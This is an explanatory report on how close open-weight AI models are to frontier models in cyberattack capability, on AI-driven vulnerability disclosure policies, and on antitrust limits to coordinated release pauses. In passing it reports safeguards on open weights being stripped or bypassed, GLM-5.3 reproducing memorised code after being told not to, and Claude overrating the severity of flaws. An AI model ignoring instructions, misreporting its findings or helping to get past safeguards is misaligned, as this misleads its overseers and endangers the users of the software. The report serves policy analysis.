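The choice of tests can change the answer by months. On the tests DeepSeek selected and published, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on, and it found a lag of eight months. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

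The Council also thinks the gap may be widening, although AISI found that it had narrowed. Both can be right, because when the leaders improve quickly, a developer can be fewer months behind and still have more to catch up on. For example, OpenAI's score on AISI's expert tasks rose from 52.4% to 71.4% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out within about two months of each other.

### The first open-weight rival to Mythos

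AISI warned that its results for GLM-5.2 did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July, the results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model could not build an exploit that ran an attacker's commands for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten runs, only 100 days after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do it.

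GLM-5.3 came closer the following month. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a complete ExploitBench exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. These totals are far lower than CAISI's percentages because they exclude partial exploits. Human researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer.

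Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the models it had been preparing for "have now arrived". The company competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

The security company Irregular found a bigger gap on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. A model that does this may score well on public flaws, such as those in ExploitBench, without being equally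 good at new ones. Epoch AI's longer estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is therefore a useful check on Anthropic's near-tie.

Other developers may have no lag on some common work. In November the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications that it had built for the test, so no model could have memorised them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. They matched or beat five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The firm did not test any Anthropic model.

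### Why a developer cannot take weights back

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen a safeguard that has failed or withdraw the model. It loses all of these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines that no one monitors. The developer can't delete those copies later.

A developer can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that someone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and could still do most normal tasks. Safeguards are limited even in unaltered models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to develop an exploit in ten practical tasks. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100%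 of Anthropic's simulated tests.

Z.ai did show some restraint. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model for two weeks before releasing the weights. Anthropic gave a similar but far longer head start. Once Z.ai had published the weights, it could not extend the head start if the partners needed more time.

### What attackers could do with cheap models

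Open-weight models can also cost much less to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, and so may not need the best model.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain most from a capable model they could run privately, because it could help with many stages of an intrusion. If so, restricting the best model does little to prevent everyday cybercrime, which doesn't depend on new browser exploits.

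Organisations then have to rely on their own security. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged them to invest in basic protections and in defences that use AI.

### Does a short lag make restraint futile?

John Gallagher, an executive at the security company Viakoo, said after the release of GLM-5.2 that the days of closely held technology "are past", because the most advanced AI is now available to everyone (SecureWorld's *Alert*). If he is right, a developer that waits loses sales without protecting anyone. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such models.

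Gallagher was wrong about GLM-5.2, which scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By September the claim was much closer to being true for models at Mythos Preview's level. Even when a rival does catch up, only further waiting becomes futile, because whatever defenders fixed before then stays fixed.

Anthropic says the partners' head start helped them find more than 10,000 flaws. Mosk's data show that the Glasswing companies published over four times as many flaws in June as in an average month of 2025. If vendors fixed a flaw and users installed the patch before August, an attacker with GLM-5.3 could no longer use it against those users.

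How much defenders can finish in four or five months depends on how early they start. In Landolt and colleagues' game, shipping a patch takes about 10 weeks with Mythos Preview, and installing it takes another nine. Work that began on 7 April would, on average, have protected everyone by about 19 August, close to GLM-5.3's arrival, while work that began in June would have taken until October. Four to five months is also shorter than the 168-day window that was best in the game's two-flaw case.

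Real users are often slower to install fixes, and attackers can exploit the flaws that those fixes reveal. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. If a head start produces many patches but users install too few of them, users can therefore be at greater risk when an open-weight model catches up.

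The futility argument is stronger if GPT-5.5 counts as catching up, since a 16-day lead is too short for most of this work. But in April, only attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards had a close match to Mythos Preview. The others had to wait for an open-weight model, so GPT-5.5's safeguards mattered as much as the restriction on Mythos Preview.

Restraint may also lengthen the lag. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. If rivals rely partly on distillation, withholding the strongest exploit-writing model from the public also prevents them from training on its answers. It would not stop a developer such as Z.ai from training the skill directly.

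If its competitors are a few months behind, a developer has good reason to plan a short wait and prioritise the most widely used software, but little reason to wait a year unless those competitors agree to wait as well.

### Defenders who never got the head start

A restricted release protects some people more than others. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia, so Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky could not use Mythos Preview to check their own products. Mosk concludes that the restriction made software more secure in some countries than in others. These companies' customers bear part of the risk, including people outside China and Russia who own a Chinese router or laptop.

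Outsiders gave these companies some help, since more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products after the launch than before. But the companies' own AI tools were much weaker than Mythos Preview.

Allied governments also worried about access, a major topic at the G7 summit in June. When a US directive then led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide, foreign customers had a new reason to consider Chinese models, as South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports. So excluding defenders can increase demand for the open-weight models that end the head start.

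Z.ai used this complaint to promote GLM-5.3. It argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen. Hugging Face's experience gives this argument some support, since it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

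That reply applies to the hospital wherever it is. But if Z.ai had waited longer, companies that Anthropic excludes would also have waited longer for the first model of this strength that they could use to find their own flaws. Z.ai could have eased this conflict by giving those companies early access, because it controlled who received the model during those two weeks. Anthropic could not do the same without changing its terms, and some of the excluded companies are in countries whose governments also employ attackers.

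## Can AI developers agree on how to disclose the flaws their models find?

An AI developer that searches other people's code with its own model can soon know of thousands of unpublished flaws, whether or not it sells the model. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still followed three different rules for disclosing such flaws, and two of those rules were changing. Agreement should be easier here than over release dates, because developers don't sell the flaws and so lose little by waiting to publish them.

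### Three policies

Anthropic's disclosure deadline is 90 days for flaws it reported to maintainers in 2026. For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, the current text of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. Anthropic announced the shorter periods on 16 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

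Google's Project Zero had changed its disclosure policy three days earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that Project Zero dropped the 90+30 rule it had used since 2021. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, and no longer adds a month for users to install the patch. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-finding project, adopted Project Zero's 2025 trial policy, but it is unclear whether it will also adopt the new deadlines.

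OpenAI has no fixed deadline for publishing flaws. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's consent, but it can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the recipient does not act diligently. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI set no deadline because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Seventeen months later, Anthropic and Google cited the progress of AI as a reason to allow less time for fixes.

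| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | None | 90 days, then 60, then 30 |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if a fix is progressing | Open-ended | None, except for rare hardware cases |
| Full details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | Usually when the vendor agrees | On the original deadline |
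| Flaws under attack | 7 days, with up to 7 more | May publish at once | 7 days, under a separate Google policy |
| Human review | Generally, but not for its open-source scanner | By a security engineer | Reports must meet its quality standards |
| Suggested fix | Included where the tools produce one | Not among the usual contents of a report | Not among its standards for a report |
| Pacing | Agrees a pace before sending one project many reports | No stated limit | No stated limit |

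If several developers find the same flaw, the shortest deadline determines how soon it can become public. Suppose Anthropic, Project Zero and OpenAI all report a serious flaw to the same project in mid-February 2027, and the maintainers need 50 days to fix it. Anthropic could publish before the fix was ready, on day 30 or, with an extension, on day 44. Project Zero's 60-day wait and OpenAI's open-ended one would then give users no protection. The three could agree on a later date, but only if they knew they had found the same flaw.

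Anthropic's two disclosure timelines can also confuse a maintainer. The company aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier, but it generally waits 30 days after a patch to publish "full technical details". Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, called similar clauses in the previous policy contradictory. The current clauses are compatible if Anthropic means a brief notice first and a full report later, but the policy does not explain how "details" differ from "full technical details".

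These policies cover flaws that the developers find themselves, so companies that use a developer's model on their own software need other rules. Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, partly because they had asked for confidentiality. Quartz (2026) reports that in May 2026, after lawmakers and others complained that smaller organisations were missing out, Anthropic let partners share findings with maintainers and the public if they disclosed responsibly.

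### How Anthropic commits to a finding it cannot yet reveal

Outsiders cannot easily check what a developer has found while the details are secret. Anthropic addresses this with a public ledger based on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one letter produces a different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file that produces the same string.

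For each finding, Anthropic writes a file containing the project, the location of the bug, a description, steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time. It hashes this file with SHA-3-512, a standard function, and publishes the hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer. Once it has sent the report, Anthropic adds the status, the severity and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of bug, and normally releases the original file. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches the published hash.

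Anthropic therefore can't rewrite a mistaken report without anyone noticing, and if another researcher publishes the same flaw first, Anthropic can show that it already had its own report. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real. It also doesn't prove the commitment date, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash first appeared. Outsiders can be sure only that the file existed by that later date, and Anthropic has added entries in occasional large batches.

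The ledger also helps outsiders notice missed deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed after 90 days, with 168 more due within a month. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. Publishing them all would have put users at risk, but extending the deadline for a whole group of flaws gives up some of the pressure that Project Zero built by publishing on time.

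### What became of the reports

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the figures from the dashboard's first day, 22 May. The table compares them with those Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. "Reported" means sent privately to maintainers.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
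| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over the 23 weeks, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number patched by about 23. Maintainers had little time to address the newest reports, so the final patched share will be higher than 12.4%. Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its November totals, so it sent more reports than the table shows.

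Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic attributes its backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws to limited capacity.

### VulnCheck's criticisms

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck is the most persistent critic of these results. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products at the end of its posts, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but its figures come mostly from Anthropic's own records.

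In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, and just 15 new fixes since early September. These figures make Anthropic's record look worse than it is. Maintainers never received most of the findings, so they could not have fixed them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that the 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never answered the report. The dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so by that count maintainers patched 208 more flaws in two months, compared with Garrity's 15.

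Garrity's argument about accuracy is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but only a sixth of the candidates had been reviewed. Anthropic explains that the figure also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. It measures how often a security firm could confirm a bug, and a maintainer may still gain nothing from a confirmed report. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

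The models also overstated how serious the flaws were. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* looks at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Another 18 flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck observed that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws found by Anthropic's models, but this is harder to interpret. The number might be low because the flaws were unimportant, but also because attackers exploit few flaws of any kind and finding flaws early is meant to prevent exploitation.

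In June, Schneier (2026) complained more broadly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. The ledger partly addresses this, because Anthropic has to reveal the details eventually if it wants anyone to check the hashes. Until it does, outsiders still depend on its totals.

### Maintainers' time is a shared resource

Everyone who finds flaws draws on the same maintainers' time, and none of them pays for it. In May, Anthropic reported that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview then took an average of two weeks to patch.

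Anthropic has since promised to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. But one developer's restraint isn't enough if others send reports to the same maintainers. Suppose a project can handle ten reports a week, and three AI developers each send four. Each developer is well below the limit, but the backlog grows by two reports a week. After half a year, 52 reports are waiting, and a new one goes unread for more than five weeks, so a 30-day deadline would pass before anyone opened it.

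If a third of the reports were duplicates, removing them before they arrived would cut the flow to eight a week, and the backlog would shrink. The developers can't find duplicates by comparing the hashes in their ledgers, because two companies that find the same bug will describe it in different words. Somebody has to see both reports, and showing undisclosed flaws to a competitor creates another chance of a leak. A trusted coordinator could compare them instead. In June, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among about 20 founders of Akrites, a shared response team meant to give critical open-source projects a single disclosure process, according to disclose.io's newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026).

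Duplicates are already common within one company's reports. By 8 October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In November the dashboard showed only 3,225 reports sent directly. Anthropic had since discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, which probably explains most of the drop. Even after the correction, 63% of its reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them.

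The promise of human review has a weak point. On 8 October Anthropic opened a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and sort the results themselves, and the disclosure policy does not cover those unreviewed findings. Taking part is optional, so maintainers can decide whether the extra work is worthwhile. The work yielded little for curl, the data-transfer tool maintained by Daniel Stenberg. Of 34 Anthropic reports that VulnCheck examined, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. But DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) notes that Stenberg credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that curl fixed in October.

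Maintainers have begun to change their rules. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because so many reports were arriving from all sources, KIberblick reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Google kept paying for bugs but changed its rates. Individual payments may fall, though Google expected its total to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. OpenAI generally stays out of bounty programmes, so its reports do not compete for this money, but they still take up maintainers' time.

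At GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop, one person, Michael Catanzaro, had tracked security reports since 2020 with support from Red Hat. Catanzaro found that reports written without AI had become unusual, and planned to stop tracking new reports on 1 November 2026. Nobody had agreed to take over when Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026) appeared in July. Some GNOME projects ban AI-generated content, so Catanzaro decided to stop forwarding security reports to their trackers, which could easily cause a real flaw to be missed.

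AI developers have offered some help. Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort bug reports. Money can pay for someone to weed out false alarms, but it takes longer to train people to know an old codebase well enough to change it safely.

Competition may encourage developers to send maintainers too many reports. Each confirmed flaw is good publicity for the model that found it, and a developer that waits to check a finding may lose the credit to a rival. If developers don't check their findings, maintainers have to do the extra work. None of the three companies gains much by publishing an unfixed flaw early, so rivalry is more likely to affect the number and quality of their reports than their disclosure deadlines.

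### Is 90 days too long or too short?

The 90-day rule was based on the assumption that whoever found a flaw was probably the only person who knew about it. This is less likely when many people can use similar models to search the same code. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand also used a language model to turn patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour.

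Even a short embargo can fail. A week after another team published a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim arranged with Linux distributors to keep a second flaw, Dirty Frag, secret for five days. Other people had independently found the same class of bug and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attacks within a day.

Project Zero gives similar reasons for its new policy. It adds that it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. Anthropic says models can also help write fixes, which should let vendors move faster.

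Opponents of shorter deadlines worry about the people who have to meet them. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports a warning from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, which is partly why it phased in the shorter deadlines. They also said that some vendors might stop trying, and that they might have to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones from other people. This last problem arises with any finder that sets a strict deadline, and it gets worse if several do.

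Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug the team sent them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. The contrast with Anthropic's 12.4% may reflect differences in the reports. Project Zero says it reports only serious flaws with a demonstrated effect on security, whereas Anthropic has sent thousands of reports, many of them unreviewed. Silvanovich's figures show that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline for a limited number of good reports, but not that they could cope if every AI developer sent them hundreds.

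The model of disclosure deadlines by Arora, Telang and Xu helps to show what the two sides disagree about. In the earlier invented example, if the vendor finishes exactly at the deadline *T*, the total cost is

*K*/*T* + *a* × *T*

where *K* reflects how hard the patch is to write and *a* is the users' daily loss during secrecy. The total is lowest when *T* = √(*K*/*a*).

| Situation | *K* | *a* | Best deadline | Total cost |
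|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 3,600 | 1 | 60 days | 120 |
| Attackers find secret flaws more easily | 3,600 | 4 | 30 days | 240 |
| Patching also becomes harder because maintainers are overloaded | 14,400 | 4 | 60 days | 480 |

Easier rediscovery halves the best deadline, and overload can then double it. In the last row, a 30-day deadline would do harm. Because the vendor bears only a quarter of the users' losses, it would still take until day 60 to fix the flaw, which would be public for a month by then. With losses after publication at 16 a day, as before, the total would rise to 840.

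Nobody has measured how much *K* and *a* have changed. They probably differ between projects, since a company with paid engineers and AI tools can write patches more easily than two volunteers can. Suggested fixes would lower *K* if they worked, but many AI-written repairs in Heldt and colleagues' experiments turned out not to work. A single deadline for everyone would avoid arguments, but because projects differ, it is likely to be too long for some and too short for others.

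Some maintainers want shorter deadlines too. GNOME shortened its disclosure deadline to 30 days for reports received from August 2026. Catanzaro had noticed that its maintainers either fixed a valid flaw within a few weeks or left it until the deadline, so the extra time achieved little. The Linux kernel project went further and began disclosing reports immediately if they look AI-generated, on the theory that attackers probably already know of any flaw an AI can find. Catanzaro thought this was too harsh on maintainers, who might rush a fix.

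Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about when to publish a flaw's details once a patch exists. Anthropic generally withholds the full details for 30 days so that users can install the patch. Project Zero no longer does this because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and it worries that a delay gives users a false sense of safety. Under Project Zero's eventual 30-day rule, a vendor that ships a patch on day 5 gives users 25 days before the details appear, while one that ships on day 29 gives them one day. Vendors would therefore have a strong reason to finish early.

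Project Zero and Anthropic also differ on whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero argues that attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. That is true, but a serious flaw does more damage if they find it, which increases *a* and favours a shorter deadline. Project Zero's approach is simpler to run. Anthropic normally accepts a maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days. This may lead to disputes that Project Zero avoids.

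### National laws that limit a common norm

Chinese vendors must tell a ministry about a flaw within two days, so if Anthropic reports a bug to a Chinese router maker, officials may know about it weeks before the public does. China's ban on publishing details before a fix exists affects Chinese finders even more. A company such as Z.ai could agree to report flaws privately and check them carefully, but it couldn't lawfully promise to publish an unfixed flaw on day 30. A norm that included Chinese developers would need another way to put pressure on slow vendors.

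The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act creates a narrower duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report, through a single EU platform, any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Most flaws that AI models find are not being exploited when the developer reports them, so they do not trigger the duty. The law can still disrupt an embargo, because a vendor that discovers an attack on its own product must tell the authorities within a day, even if the other vendors keeping the flaw secret would prefer to wait. The conflict is limited, since coordinators usually advise publishing sooner once attacks begin, and Anthropic and Google already shorten their disclosure deadlines to seven days in that case.

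### What the developers still need to settle

The three companies already share the beginnings of a norm. They report flaws privately first, usually have a person check what a model has found, and move faster when attackers are using a flaw. Anthropic and Google are also moving to the same 30-day period for serious flaws, although Google will adopt it a year later. There is no public sign that they negotiated this, and both may have reacted to the same evidence of rediscovery.

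OpenAI is the exception in having no disclosure deadline, but it could adopt one without anyone else's consent. Developers can also suggest fixes and clearly label AI-generated reports without an agreement, and a developer loses little by doing any of these things alone.

The harder questions concern several developers at once. The developers need a way to learn that they have found the same flaw, a rule for choosing one publication date, and a limit on the combined number of reports a project receives. They also have to decide whether unreviewed reports count towards that limit, including those a maintainer has asked for. A developer that slows down alone may only make room for a rival's reports, and the rival gets the credit for the flaws.

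Syed and Khan propose software that would let organisations share control over a disclosure. A person approves sending a specific message to specific recipients, based on one version of the evidence. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and someone has to review the disclosure again. A test version accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones, but the researchers wrote the cases themselves, and no maintainer has used the software on a real flaw. It would help prevent accidental or outdated disclosures, but it would not give people more time to review them.

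Maintainers can set some of the terms for disclosure without waiting for AI developers to agree, much as Project Zero set a deadline without needing vendors to agree. A project can demand a working demonstration of each bug, or handle minor reports in public as curl does. But a large project that many companies depend on has more power to insist on its terms than an image library maintained by two volunteers, because a finder with a deadline can always publish without the volunteers' cooperation.

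## Does competition law prevent developers from agreeing to wait?

AI developers could settle most of their differences over disclosure without changing anything they sell. But if they promised each other to hold back their models, competitors would be agreeing on when customers can buy a product. In the United States, such a promise could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

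### What counts as an agreement

A developer that delays a model on its own does not break section 1, which applies only when two or more companies agree. A shared understanding counts as an agreement, even if nothing is signed. But the legal researcher Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies in a small market may watch each other and behave alike without breaking the law.

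In the earlier two-developer example, A and B are probably acting lawfully if each decides separately to keep waiting, based on public information about the other's launches. If they settle on a date by telephone, they have made an agreement. Even exchanging planned release dates without promising anything is risky, because Felstead counts such dates among the commercial secrets that help rivals coordinate. Asking a rival privately whether it will wait is therefore the legally riskiest way to get the assurance that a stag hunt requires.

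### Why a joint delay resembles a limit on output

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Which method a court uses can decide the case. Under the *per se* rule, developers could not defend a joint delay by showing that it had prevented attacks.

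Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of an output limit. If all the leading developers agreed not to sell their next models for 12 weeks, customers who would have bought from the first to launch would have no alternative supplier, and the developers would have less reason to cut the prices of their older models. Members of an ordinary cartel limit output to profit from higher prices, whereas developers that hold back a model expect to lose sales. That suggests a different motive, but the developers might also save money by racing less, so a court would have reason to doubt that they were making a sacrifice.

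Courts do not condemn every output limit outright. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), on limits to televised college football, the Supreme Court weighed the facts because sports teams cannot compete without some common rules, though it still ruled against the college association. That reasoning would not help AI developers much, because they can and do sell models without agreeing on a release date. Courts may also hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement, which could help developers.

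### Is safety a defence?

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, so the engineers could not justify their agreement by arguing that competition was bad for engineering.

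Felstead therefore doubts that a safety defence would succeed even under the rule of reason, but suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. The point about outsiders seems weak, because a badly designed bridge also mainly endangers people who did not hire the engineer, and the court still struck down the society's rule.

Developers could argue that their agreement was narrower than the engineers', which banned price bidding on every project indefinitely. A 12-week delay for models that failed a published test would leave developers free to compete on price and quality, and to release all their other models. Arguing that the delay gave customers a safer product would also serve developers better than arguing that competition itself was too dangerous.

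### Four arrangements, from low risk to high

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead describes in five steps:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
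4. The developers investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Under such a scheme, if Claude Mythos Preview had failed a test of its exploit writing in April 2026, that could also have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 later that month.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, sign separate contracts with the same auditor, or obey a law that requires them to pause. Voluntary pauses raise little concern because nobody has agreed to anything, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The two contract options are harder to reconcile with competition law, and the table lists them alongside two milder kinds of cooperation.

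| Arrangement | What could make it unlawful | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing flaw and threat data | The talks spread to prices, customers or launch plans | Usually lawful, with some protection by statute |
| Common test standards | Large companies design tests that keep rivals out | Weighed case by case |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | One developer's failed test stops another's product | Uncertain |
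| Binding agreement to delay | Competitors limit what customers can buy | Possibly condemned outright |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives common tests some protection. Under the Act, courts must judge joint research contracts and organisations that develop standards case by case. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that design security tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Developers could therefore agree on how to measure a model's ability to write exploits, but the Act would not protect an agreement to keep any model above a certain score off the market.

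A shared threshold can also hurt smaller rivals. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set the threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach customers. It also cites an April ProMarket analysis arguing that Project Glasswing might break section 1, and notes that the project's members share sensitive technical information and have exclusive access to the model. Anthropic could lawfully decide by itself to restrict Mythos Preview, but a security company left out of the programme would have a stronger complaint if its competitors had helped choose the members.

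With a shared auditor, no developer signs a contract with a competitor, but each promises to stop when the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks this may work like a joint output limit, although an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason. Separate contracts alone are not a reliable defence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors that had each dealt with the same cinema chain, because each knew that the chain had asked the others for the same terms.

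An auditor avoids most of this risk if its findings affect only the company it inspected. This is true of the outside evaluators that Anthropic has given employee-like access. They would become part of a joint restraint if a bad finding at Anthropic also obliged OpenAI to wait.

### An enforceable pact is also good evidence

A binding agreement to delay has to specify what starts and ends the delay, how developers check each other's compliance, and how a developer that cheats is penalised. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pact would fail without that penalty. But Felstead notes that these same terms establish that an agreement exists and what it says. Someone suing the developers could read the contract, the notices of failed tests and the auditor's reports, rather than having to infer a secret deal from price movements, as may be necessary with an ordinary cartel.

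The penalty might not work either, because US courts generally refuse to enforce unlawful agreements. A developer that released early could keep its extra sales and argue that its promise was never binding. A vaguer understanding would leave less evidence but would also give each developer less assurance that the others would wait.

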